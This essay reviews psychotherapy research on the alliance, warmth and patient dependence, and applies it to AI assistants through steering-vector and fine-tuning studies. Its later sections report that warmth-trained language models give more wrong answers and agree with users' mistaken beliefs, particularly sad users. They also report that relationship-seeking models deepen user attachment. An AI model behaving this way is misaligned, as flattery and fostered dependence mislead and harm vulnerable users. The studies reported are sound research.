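One better test compares each patient with herself over time. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed data on 5,350 patients from 17 studies in nine countries. Patients usually reported their symptoms at the beginning of a session and rated the alliance at the end. The researchers could therefore check whether, when a patient rated the alliance higher than she usually did, she had fewer symptoms than usual in the following week. A sociable temperament can't explain such a pattern, because it stays the same from session to session.

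Over the first seven sessions, a better alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms predicted a better alliance. The first link was stronger among patients who had good alliances and mild symptoms overall, so patients with poor alliances and severe symptoms, who most need help, may benefit least from this cycle.

This test rules out stable differences between patients as an explanation, but not things that change from week to week. Suppose a therapist teaches a useful exercise in session four. The patient leaves pleased and rates the alliance highly, then does the exercise at home and feels better by session five. Her alliance rating rose before her symptoms fell, but the exercise made her better.

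Another approach is to compare therapists. *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation* (Baldwin, Wampold and Imel, 2007) separated differences between therapists from differences between patients of the same therapist, in a sample of 331 patients. Therapists who formed better alliances on average had patients who did better, but differences in alliance among a single therapist's patients did not predict outcome. If the correlation existed only because some patients bond and recover easily, alliance should have predicted outcome among patients of the same therapist. Therapists' average alliances should have predicted little, as long as the easy patients were spread evenly among them.

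The result suggests that therapists contribute something, but not that the alliance is what they contribute. A therapist whose patients like her may also be better at working out what is wrong with them, and patients don't choose therapists at random. Later research has not settled the matter. The few studies that make this separation have mixed results, according to Coyne's doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* by Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021). Del Re and colleagues' own, much larger meta-analysis does support the claim that therapists with better average alliances get somewhat better results, according to Flückiger and colleagues' summary in *Psychotherapy Works*.

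Which therapist a patient sees also explains only a limited part of the outcome. Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, analysed the outcomes of 6,146 patients of about 581 therapists. After allowing for how ill patients were at the start, they found that differences between therapists accounted for about 5% of the variation. The therapists' age, gender, experience and degree explained little of it.

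A third method, instrumental-variable analysis, uses something that changes the alliance and can affect the outcome only through that change. Suppose a clinic draws lots to decide which therapists are coached in building an alliance. The draw has nothing to do with how easily their patients bond or recover. If the coached therapists' patients rate the alliance 0.5 SD higher and end up 0.1 SD less depressed, then improving the alliance by one SD lowers depression by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 SD.

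The calculation is valid only if coaching affects depression solely through the alliance. If the therapists also learned to notice when a patient was hiding something, the estimate would be too high, and there is usually no way to check for other effects like this. Bo and colleagues report that instrumental-variable analyses have confirmed the link between alliance and outcome but don't estimate its size, so this is weak support.

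*Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* (Lindqvist Bagge, Holmqvist and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which training therapists improved the alliance but not patients' outcomes, though one of the studies had only five therapists. In a third study, patients had fewer symptoms when a supervisor helped their therapist with the alliance.

The two disappointing results are less damaging than they look, because studies of this kind would probably miss a real effect. With the figures from the clinic example, coaching would reduce depression by 0.1 SD, and researchers would need roughly 1,600 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. They would need even more if each therapist treated several patients, since patients of the same therapist tend to have similar outcomes.

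### Liking the therapist and agreeing on the work

Even if the alliance helps, the emotional bond may not be the part that helps. *Therapeutic Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Wolf, van Oppen and colleagues, 2022) used data from two trials with 208 patients. After the fourth session, patients and therapists answered separate sets of questions about goals, tasks and the bond. Assessors who didn't know which treatment a patient had received rated symptoms from 0 to 40.

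Patients who scored 10 points higher, out of a possible 60, on agreement about goals or tasks finished treatment with symptoms about 2 points lower. For the bond, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers considered even the 2-point difference too small to matter clinically. They also cite an earlier study of cognitive therapy for depression in which agreement on goals and tasks was related to outcome and the bond was not.

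These findings weaken the case that warmth is what heals, but they don't show that it is useless. The average bond score was 52 out of 60, so almost everyone felt liked, and we can learn little from the data about how people would do with a cold therapist. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% interval for a 10-point difference in the bond score runs from 2.2 fewer symptom points to 1.6 more, so the bond could matter as much as the goals do. The treatment also consisted largely of exercises, so warmth might matter more for someone whose main problem is loneliness.

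Patients and therapists in these trials also barely agreed about how good their alliance was (the correlation was 0.16). A therapist who believes she is being warm may not seem warm to her patient, so any study of warmth has to measure what the patient perceives as well as what the therapist does.

### Experiments with warmer practitioners

The most direct test is to randomly assign some patients to a warm practitioner. Flückiger and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers can't ethically or even conceptually assign patients to a good or bad alliance. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) avoided much of this problem by varying the practitioner's behaviour instead, in a trial of fake acupuncture for irritable bowel syndrome.

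Researchers randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) to three groups. One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two had six sessions of sham acupuncture over three weeks, with a needle that slid back into its handle instead of piercing the skin. In the "limited" group, the practitioner spent less than five minutes with the patient at the first visit and explained that this was a scientific study in which practitioners had been told not to converse with patients. In the "augmented" group, the first visit lasted 45 minutes. The practitioner was friendly, listened actively, expressed confidence in the treatment, said things like "I can understand how difficult IBS must be for you", and asked what patients thought had caused their illness and what it meant to them.

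The same four acupuncturists treated both groups, after 20 hours of training. The researchers filmed every session and checked a random 10%, of which 97% followed the script. The nurses who assessed the patients didn't know which group each patient was in.

| Result after three weeks | Waiting list | Limited contact | Warm, confident contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate relief of symptoms | 28% | 44% | 62% |
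| Moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Fall in symptom severity (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |

The two fake treatments differed by about half a standard deviation on the severity scale. The fake needles themselves added little on that scale, since the limited group did not do significantly better than the waiting list. The results were similar at six weeks among patients who stayed on the fake treatment. Patients were randomly assigned to practitioners, so their easy temperament or early improvement can't explain the difference.

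The trial is good evidence that a practitioner's behavior can relieve symptoms, but it doesn't isolate warmth. Patients in the augmented group spent far more time with the practitioner, could talk through their illness, and were told confidently that the treatment would work. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* points out that the practitioner also showed this group signs of competence along with warmth, for example by claiming to have plenty of experience with the condition.

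The two groups' expectations may also have differed. After three weeks, similar shares of both groups believed that the acupuncture was real. By six weeks, 84% of the augmented group still believed it, but only 56% of the limited group did. Perhaps kindness made the treatment more believable, in which case belief was part of how kindness worked, or perhaps the confident forecast made it more believable.

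The comparison group was also hardly neutral, because the practitioner told those patients she wasn't allowed to talk, which some may have found off-putting. The half SD difference may therefore partly reflect the harm of being ignored, as well as the benefit of warmth. Patients also rated their own symptoms, and they may have reported more relief to please a practitioner who was kind to them.

Warmth may also have little effect without an explanation of why the treatment should work. *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale*, a report on three randomised studies, describes fake psychological treatments that worked only when the experimenter explained why they should and was also trustworthy, friendly and empathetic. This fits the suggestion by Blease and Kelley that common factors need a credible technique. If they are right, an experiment that kept the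 friendliness but removed the explanation might find no effect.

Strupp and Hadley's *Specific vs Nonspecific Factors in Psychotherapy* (1979) compared experienced psychotherapists with college professors who had no training in therapy but were known for forming understanding relationships with students. The professors' patients, also students, improved on average about as much as the therapists' patients. People often cite this result as proof that a kind person is as good as a therapist.

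Strupp and Hadley's result is best read only as a reason to doubt that professional technique was essential for students with fairly ordinary troubles. The groups were small, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. With 15 people in each of two groups, for example, they would miss a true difference of 0.5 SD about three times in four. Two treatments can also produce similar results because neither does very much. Finally, the experiment varied training rather than warmth. To learn what the professors' warmth contributed, Strupp and Hadley would have needed a group of equally untrained professors who were not warm.

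### The dispute over common factors

Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers reviewed this debate in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (2019) and concluded that nobody knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both. Del Río Olvera and colleagues call this the only conclusion the evidence allows.

Cuijpers and his colleagues set out standards for showing that something is a working ingredient of therapy. It must change before the patient improves, and more of it should bring more improvement. Researchers must rule out other causes and have a convincing theory of how it works. Experiments that change the ingredient should also produce the improvement. The reviewers judge that no factor, common or specific, meets all these standards. The alliance meets the timing standard fairly well, because of the session-by-session studies, but meets the experimental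 one poorly.

They also object to the argument that therapies that work about equally well must share their active ingredients. Aspirin and a nap can both relieve a headache in different ways. Likewise, one therapy might ease depression by getting people out of the house and another by changing how they think about failure.

In *Psychotherapy Works*, Flückiger and colleagues argue for the common-factors view, saying that when researchers compare therapies that are all meant to work, the differences are small or negligible and do not grow over time. In 25 studies that followed patients after treatment, the results of psychodynamic therapies (those descended from psychoanalysis) neither improved nor worsened relative to those of other therapies. If specific techniques accounted for most of the benefit, we might expect at least some of them to produce better results than others.

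They also think that many trials have been unfair to common factors. To show that a technique matters, researchers often compare it with a deliberately weakened supportive treatment. In one trial, therapists in the "nondirective" group were not allowed to offer suggestions, advice or ways of coping. Flückiger and colleagues call such treatments "intent-to-fail" interventions. They are a poor test of what a good relationship can do, since most good therapists also give advice.

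This complaint is fair, but it also applies to the common-factors side. The limited practitioner in the acupuncture trial was also set up to do badly, having been instructed not to converse. A fair test of warmth needs a less warm practitioner who is still polite, attentive and useful.

The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Cuijpers and his colleagues don't claim that the relationship is unimportant, and *Psychotherapy Works*, which extends Wampold's contextual model, keeps a pathway for specific techniques. The critics seem right about what researchers have proved. But the acupuncture trial and the session-by-session results together make it more likely than not that a good relationship has some benefit. Its separate effect is probably smaller than the correlation implies, and nobody has measured how much of that effect comes from warmth.

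### What carries over to AI

The alliance seems to matter even when therapist and patient are not in the same room. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome in 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, almost exactly the figure for face-to-face therapy. But this kind of therapy usually involves a human therapist. A patient may value an email because a particular person took the trouble to write it, and an assistant's message might lack that value even if the words were the same.

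The difficulty of telling cause from effect in psychotherapy trials is more certain to apply to supportive AI than the benefits of a good alliance are. If a company finds that users who rate its assistant as caring are less depressed a month later, those users may have liked the assistant because they were already recovering. Alliance scores are open to the same doubt, whether users give them to a chatbot or patients give them to a therapist.

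Experiments on warmth are easier to run with AI than with human practitioners, who need scripts, training and cameras to keep them consistent. Kind people also find it hard to treat someone coolly on request. Developers can give two groups of users the same exercises, explanations and amount of time, and change only how warmly the assistant speaks. They can also vary warmth separately from confident forecasts, which Kaptchuk and colleagues combined. They can control the conduct that is supposed to produce an alliance, but not the alliance itself, because it depends partly on the user.

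Psychotherapy research is much less helpful on dependence, because it generally treats a strong bond as good. Flückiger and colleagues advise therapists to create "a warm emotional bond" and to maintain the alliance throughout treatment. They don't discuss whether a bond can be too strong. A patient who feels deeply understood and a patient who can't face a weekend without her therapist might both give the bond the highest marks on a questionnaire.

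Good therapists pay attention to the problem. In a conversation that Flückiger and colleagues use to illustrate the alliance, a client who worries a great deal calls the therapist the expert and asks, "aren't you going to tell me what I should do?" The therapist thanks him for his trust but steers him back to the diary of thoughts and behaviour they had agreed on. The client grumbles that it is hard work, and they discuss why he is reluctant, though an assistant that simply told him what to do might have pleased him more.

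But most of the outcome measures in the 2018 meta-analysis cover symptoms, relationships with other people or general functioning, and the researchers don't list dependence on the therapist as a category. They do list dropping out of treatment, which they count as a bad outcome. That makes sense when therapy has a planned end, because patients who leave early miss part of it. Use of an assistant has no planned end, so a user who stays may be getting steady help or may have become unable to stop.

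## When patients depend on their therapist

When asked directly in several surveys, 5% to 18% of patients said they depended on their therapist, according to Geurtzen, Karremans and colleagues (2023) in *"I Need You!" Patients' Care Dependency Patterns During Psychotherapy for Personality Disorders*. They cite a study by Leitner's team in which 18% of patients and former patients felt highly dependent or had once felt so. Such patients may regard the therapist as the most important person in their life, or the only one they can trust. The paper also cites a study of 134 people who had had face-to-face therapy for depression. About 29% of them felt worse after it ended because they missed the conversations.

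Neither grief nor missing the conversations is necessarily a sign of dependence. We also can't determine from surveys like these whether therapy made people dependent or whether dependent people were more likely to seek it.

Better evidence is scarce, partly because few researchers look for harm. Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, cite a review of 132 trials of psychological treatments. Researchers in only a fifth of the trials said they had monitored adverse effects, and even fewer reported any. If a trial report doesn't mention dependence, the most likely reason is that the researchers didn't ask about it.

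### A questionnaire about dependence

Geurtzen and colleagues developed the Care Dependency Questionnaire to measure how much patients depend on a particular therapist or treatment, rather than how dependent they are by temperament. They expected this dependence to have three parts: a passive and submissive attitude, an emotional need for the therapist, and a belief that nothing else would help. They wrote 41 statements and tested them on 36 patients, then dropped some and reworded others. They called the questionnaire "Therapy experience" to avoid putting people off. In the main study, 742 Dutch outpatients rated 36 statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree).

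The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. The passive and submissive statements turned out to form two groups, and so did the emotional ones. The researchers dropped one group from each pair, which left 18 statements in three subscales:

- **Submissive dependency** is reliance on the therapist for guidance and decisions. A sample statement is "I need advice from my therapist when I have to make a decision."
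- **Need for contact** is the wish to stay in touch with the therapist and the fear of having to stop. One statement is "I dread ending the contact with my therapist at the end of the treatment."
- **Lack of perceived alternatives** is the belief that only this treatment or therapist can help, as in "Only my therapist can help me with my problems."

The passive statements they dropped described patients who leave the initiative to the therapist. These patients tended to have more symptoms and a worse alliance, and more often had signs of a dependent personality. A patient who waits for instructions may not care much which therapist gives them.

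The remaining questions seem to measure something other than personality. Total scores correlated at only 0.28 with symptoms of dependent personality disorder, but at 0.58 with agreement that "I am dependent on my treatment."

### Feeling close and needing contact

The other group of statements that the researchers dropped is the most useful part of the study for understanding warmth. They wrote statements such as "My therapist cares about me" and "When I am with my therapist, I can be myself" to measure dependence, but later decided that these described a normal or healthy bond. The table shows how patients' scores on this bond scale and on the three final subscales correlated with other measures.

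| Scale | Agreement with "I am dependent on my treatment" | Bond score on a standard alliance questionnaire | Severity of symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive dependency | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Need for contact | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Lack of perceived alternatives | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Emotional bond (dropped) | 0.24 | 0.72 | −0.20 |

Patients with a closer bond had somewhat milder symptoms, while those with a greater need for contact had somewhat more severe ones. Yet scores for bond and need for contact correlated at 0.52 (0.58 in the factor analysis). If both scores follow a bell curve, about 67 in 100 patients with an above-average bond also have an above-average need for contact. The other 33 feel closer to their therapist than average but have a below-average need for contact.

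Bond and need for contact are related to symptoms in opposite directions, so a researcher who combined them would miss both relationships. An equally weighted sum of the two scores would correlate with symptoms at only about −0.02. It is more informative to compare patients who have the same score on one measure. Among patients with equally strong bonds, a need for contact one SD higher would go with symptoms about (0.16 + 0.20 × 0.52) / (1 − 0.52²) = 0.36 SD more severe. Among patients with an equal need for contact, a bond one SD stronger would go with symptoms about 0.39 SD milder. These figures are rough because only 376 of the patients had recent symptom scores.

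This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to design an assistant that people feel close to without needing it. But both scores measure what patients felt, not what their therapists did. The researchers also relied partly on their own judgement to separate healthy from unhealthy closeness. When they analysed all the groups of statements together, the bond belonged to the same general factor as the three subscales they kept. A sceptic could say that feeling close is a mild form of dependence, and that people with milder symptoms have the milder form.

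Dependent patients had a better alliance with their therapists, although the researchers had expected a worse one. Total dependency had correlations of about 0.3 with each part of the alliance. This fits Berk and Parker's view that therapy needs some dependence to work. Another possible, less comfortable explanation is that a relationship that looks unusually good can conceal excessive dependence. Schwab (2025) cites this suggestion by Linden's team in *Die deutsche Version des Care Dependency Questionnaires*, a dissertation on the questionnaire's German version.

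We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, because each patient answered only once. Some had barely begun treatment, while a quarter had been to more than 173 sessions. Patients who had recovered and left were not in the sample, so those in very long treatment may have stayed because they were still ill, because they couldn't face leaving, or both. Only about a quarter of the patients invited took part.

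### Following patients through treatment

In ICARE, Glanert and colleagues followed 100 patients through an eight-week day programme for depression in Lübeck, Germany. Patients reported their symptoms every week on a scale from 0 to 27 and filled in the Care Dependency Questionnaire in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Between weeks 2 and 8, total dependency fell by 0.60 SD. Lack of perceived alternatives fell most (0.70 SD) and need for contact least (0.33 SD). So patients don't always become more dependent the longer they see a therapist, at least over eight weeks. But dependency may have risen in the first two weeks, before anyone measured it, and patients knew from the start that the programme would end.

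In the main analysis, only lack of perceived alternatives was significantly related to depression. Each additional point on its seven-point scale was associated with 0.44 more points on the depression scale. That is small compared with the average improvement during treatment, which was 3 points in one type of therapy and 5 in the other. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers tested four scores (the three subscales and the total) and the *p*-value for this one was 0.036. If dependency were unrelated to depression, the chance of getting at least one *p*-value this low across four tests could be as high as 14%.

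More of the scores were related to depression in two further analyses. When the researchers left out 12 patients with a history of disorders such as addiction or bipolar disorder, need for contact and the total score were also related to depression. When they instead added 75 patients from an earlier round of the study, all the scores were related to it. The larger sample makes it more likely that the association is real, but Glanert and colleagues say that other studies need to confirm it.

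Geurtzen and colleagues' 2023 study was longer, and its results were more complicated. It followed 113 patients with personality disorders through nine months of group therapy, which most attended four or five days a week. On average, lack of perceived alternatives fell from 4.6 to 3.6, but need for contact rose from 3.5 to 4.3. Submissive dependency hardly changed. The total score fell only from 4.1 to 3.9, which does not show the larger changes in the first two measures.

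By the end, these patients were more afraid of losing their therapists but also saw more ways of managing without them. Those who came to see more alternatives tended to improve more, whereas changes in need for contact were unrelated to improvement. The subscale for lack of perceived alternatives would therefore probably be a better single warning sign than the one for need for contact, although dreading the end of therapy may still be distressing in itself.

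The study also found that, on average, patients came to see more alternatives to their therapist. This counts against the idea that patients come to undervalue friends and family once they have a therapist. Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that therapists may have helped by talking about other sources of support as therapy neared its end.

The evidence for these changes is weaker than the number of patients suggests, because the tests of change over time used only the 35 people who answered the questionnaire at all six points. The researchers also excluded 20 people who left treatment early.

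It is unclear why need for contact rose in this study but fell in ICARE. Eight weeks may be too short for it to grow, but it also grew in an eight-week study that the Dutch team published in 2019. In that study, 136 psychology students who were learning cognitive behavioural therapy treated one another's psychological symptoms. The patients may explain the difference, since people with personality disorders often have trouble with attachment, but that wouldn't explain why need for contact grew among the students.

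### Illness as a cause of dependence

These studies are at least as consistent with recovery reducing dependence as with dependence slowing recovery. Suppose a woman arrives at a clinic so depressed that she can't imagine anything else helping her. By week six, medication has lifted her mood, and it occurs to her that she could go back to her choir. Her score for lack of perceived alternatives falls because she is less depressed. A researcher would see dependency and depression fall together, as they would if dependence had been keeping her away from the choir and making her ill.

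Reverse causation is an especially serious problem for lack of perceived alternatives, because hopelessness is common in depression. One statement on the subscale is "Without this treatment, my problems will continue to exist." Many depressed people would agree with that whether or not they depended on their therapist. For others, it may be true. The clinic in the personality disorder study accepted only patients for whom earlier treatment had failed, so patients who saw no alternative may well have already tried several other treatments.

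The ICARE researchers measured patients repeatedly, but this doesn't solve the problem. They related dependency scores to depression scores throughout treatment. They did not test whether a rise in a patient's dependency came before her symptoms worsened, which is the kind of test used in the session-by-session studies of the alliance. Even that test could be misleading if something else affected both dependency and symptoms, such as the medication that 81% of the patients were taking.

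Illness may also explain why dependent patients want to stay in treatment. At the end of the nine months, patients who saw fewer alternatives had a stronger wish to continue (a correlation of 0.40). The correlation dropped to 0.22 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how ill patients still were. They had complete data for only about 33 people, so they could easily have missed a real link. Patients' agreement that they depended on their treatment still predicted the wish to continue (0.42).

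The students are a useful case because most of them were not very ill. Their dependency scores were low, and higher scores did not predict less improvement. But students who saw fewer alternatives had a stronger wish to continue, even after the researchers adjusted for symptoms at the end. This is closer to dependence in the sense of a need that exceeds the benefit, though it is only a wish, and the researchers did not check whether the students coped worse when their sessions stopped.

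### Close relationships and clear goals

In ICARE, Glanert and colleagues found no significant difference in dependency between patients who received the cognitive behavioral analysis system of psychotherapy (CBASP) and those who received metacognitive therapy. CBASP therapists work directly with the relationship and tell patients, in a disciplined way, what feelings their behaviour provokes. Metacognitive therapists keep more distance and teach patients to postpone worrying and brooding. The comparison is a rough test of whether a close relationship causes dependence, because if it does, CBASP should produce more of it.

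This is slight evidence against a simple link between closeness and dependence. With only 41 patients in one group and 55 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 SD or more. Staff and patients had also chosen the therapy together, partly according to diagnosis, and both groups spent much of the week in other shared activities. Therapists who disclose their feelings, including negative ones, are not necessarily warmer, so in the terms used for assistants, the comparison is more about self-disclosure than warmth.

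In *Patients' perceived lack of goal clarity in psychological treatments*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2020) found that, among the same 742 outpatients, those with unclear goals were slightly less dependent on their therapist, not more, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.17. They also had a worse alliance with their therapist. The researchers suggest that patients who are satisfied with a treatment are keener to get more out of it, including more of the therapist's help.

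The correlations are small, but they are a reason not to assume that setting clear goals will stop an assistant from creating dependence. Lack of perceived alternatives was again the more worrying sign. Patients who scored higher on it thought they needed more sessions before they could function independently (0.32), even after the researchers controlled for how many they had already had.

### Problems with the questionnaire

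If a questionnaire has three subscales, its questions should fall into the same three groups when different patients answer them. When Schwab tested this with 376 German patients who had depression or borderline personality disorder, including patients from ICARE, the questions about need for contact stayed together, but those from the other two subscales mixed. Four of these formed a new group that Schwab calls excessive trust in the therapist, which combines the belief that the therapist knows best with the belief that one would give up without the therapist.

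Schwab thinks the main reason is that the Dutch team analysed the questions for each expected dimension separately, so they could not have noticed that some belonged with questions from another dimension. In *Psychometrische Validierung der deutschen Version des Care Dependency Questionnaire* (2025), Schwab, Geurtzen and colleagues propose a shorter version with three subscales of four questions each, and describe their study as a pilot. For now, results on the need for contact subscale are easier to compare between studies than results on the other subscales.

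The link between dependency and a good alliance was also less consistent in Germany. It was 0.38 among 65 patients who answered a version of the alliance questionnaire that the Dutch team had used, but only 0.07 among 219 who answered a different one. The first group all had borderline personality disorder, while most of the second had depression, so we can't tell whether the questionnaire or the patients made the difference.

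The heading of a questionnaire may affect how patients answer questions about dependence. Dependency scores correlated at only 0.24 with separate questions asking patients to rate their own dependence. Schwab points out that those questions appeared under a heading about the negative effects of psychotherapy, and that patients may have been reluctant to report something they didn't regard as negative. If so, researchers who ask about dependence only as a side effect will underestimate it.

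### Healthy and unhealthy dependency

A lower score on the Care Dependency Questionnaire isn't necessarily better. The psychologist Robert Bornstein places healthy dependency between destructive overdependence and dysfunctional detachment. For example, a widow whose husband always did the taxes shows healthy dependency if she asks her nephew to explain the form and fills it in herself the following year. She is overdependent if she hands him the form every year although she could manage it, and detached if she pays a fine rather than ask him.

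People with healthy dependency generally think of themselves as competent, according to research by Huprich's team that Schwab cites. They ask for help in ways that strengthen their relationships and don't smother the other person. Dependent people may also seek help sooner and cooperate better with treatment. That may be why Bornstein's review of research on dependent personality found evidence that dependency helps treatment as well as evidence that it hinders treatment.

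The distinction affects what counts as progress. Bornstein recommends helping overdependent patients become more autonomous, but a detached patient may first need to learn to rely on someone. After two months of therapy, a man who has never confided in anybody might look forward to his sessions and be sorry to lose them, so that his need for contact has risen from 1 to 4. That may be progress, particularly if he has also started talking to his wife. A researcher who counted every rise in dependency as harm would record that treatment had harmed him.

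It is harder to say when dependency on a therapist becomes unhealthy. Bornstein and Languirand's Relationship Profile Test has separate scales for healthy dependency, overdependence and detachment, but it measures a lasting personality trait rather than reliance on one therapist. The Care Dependency Questionnaire measures that reliance but doesn't distinguish healthy from unhealthy reliance. Geurtzen and colleagues ask whether some level of dependency, or some pattern of change in it during treatment, reduces symptoms more than others. None of these studies has identified such a level or pattern.

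## Experiments that change how warm an AI is

To measure how an assistant's warmth affects users, researchers need at least two versions that differ in warmth and in as little else as possible. The versions should be equally competent, give the same advice and agree with the user equally often. Suppose a man writes that he has cancelled on an old friend for the third time. A cool assistant might reply, "You could message her tonight and suggest a particular day." A warm one could give the same advice after saying, "It sounds as if you feel bad about this, and I can see why it gets harder each time." The warm reply should not tell him he was right to put himself first, which would add sycophancy, or say that the assistant hates letting its own friends down, which would add relationship-seeking.

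Even if two assistants are well matched apart from their warmth, their conversations will soon differ. A user may tell the warmer one about the argument that led to his problem, for example, and it can then give him better advice. This difference is acceptable, because getting people to disclose more is one of the ways warmth might help. The researchers only have to make sure that the warmth caused it.

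### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors

The easiest way to make an assistant warmer is to prompt it with a written instruction, such as "be caring and encouraging", before each conversation. This works with any model, including the strongest commercial ones, but users can undo it. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the assistant to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example by talking to them like a close friend. Prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. If lonely people assigned to a cooler assistant ask it to act like a friend and it does, the two groups in a trial will end up with similar assistants, and the trial will underestimate the effects of warmth.

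A second method is fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of the style they want. The model then uses that style without being instructed to, but the training can change other things about it. Varying warmth in small steps is also awkward, because developers must train a separate version for each level.

Kirk and colleagues used a third method, a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector *v* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations *h* at one layer, so the model continues with *h* + λ*v*. The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of the change. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 0.5 the researchers add half the vector, and at −1 they subtract the whole vector, which pushes the model the opposite way.

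To find the vector, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the model's score changed only slightly, by less than 0.25 points, even at strong settings (λ of 1.5 or −1.5).

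Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so Kirk and colleagues had to use an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the leading systems of the time. A steering vector also captures every difference between the two sets of example replies. If the friendly examples agree with the user more often, adding the vector will make the model more agreeable as well as friendlier.

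### Warmth training and wrong answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed a similar problem with fine-tuning in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations in a warmer style. The instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), told GPT-4o to keep every fact, avoid making the replies much longer, express empathy, validate feelings and offer reassurance. But they also asked for "closeness", including a tone that suggests "ongoing rapport", which is nearer to relationship-seeking than to warmth.

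The researchers trained five models on these replies and tested them on questions with known answers. Wrong answers became more common by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, so people who cite the study may mean quite different figures.)

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it. This is a particular problem for a trial of emotional support, where many users will be sad and some will be wrong about why they are sad. If the warm group did no better than the cool group, it might be because kindness doesn't help, or because it helped but bad advice did harm.

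To check whether any extra training would have made the models worse, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process itself is unlikely to explain the warm models' extra errors. Reply length doesn't explain them either. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, but after adjusting for length, the researchers still found 7.0 points more errors.

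Standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics mostly failed to reveal the problem, and only the smallest model did noticeably worse on one of them. A researcher who relied on such tests could therefore report that two assistants were equally competent even though the warm one was more likely to tell a sad user something false. It would be safer to test both assistants on the kinds of messages users will send, including some from users who are upset and mistaken.

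Ibrahim and colleagues also tried making the models warmer with a prompt. Accuracy often fell here too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. Prompting may therefore harm competence less than fine-tuning does, although users can override it more easily. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict between kindness and accuracy better or worse. The researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but they don't know whether that would solve the problem.

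### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues used their steering vector in a month-long trial with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. They set λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and randomly assigned about 400 people to each level. Participants talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% continued to the last day, and dropout was similar across the groups.

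The researchers randomised two other features. Half the participants talked to the AI about personal matters such as health, work and relationships, while the other half debated British government policy with it. Separately, half had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half had one that started afresh each time. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session with one of the models and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

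The main comparison was between relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) and relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). The table shows how much higher people rated the relationship-seeking models, or their own reactions to them, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
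| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over ("separation distress") | +6.04 |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice or wanting to consult it between sessions | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The helpfulness result suggests that people didn't simply prefer a more competent assistant. Its 95% interval runs from −1.85 to 2.29, so a large difference is unlikely. But the result reflects users' impressions, and an assistant can seem helpful while giving poor advice.

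In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking models, and the rest from people growing to like the avoiding ones more. A company that chose between models by surveying people after one conversation would overestimate how much they would enjoy the relationship-seeking one a month later.

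Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking models, while people's sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues see this as liking and wanting diverging. However, the rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people had become steadily more attached. It is also unclear how well a single item about sadness measures wanting.

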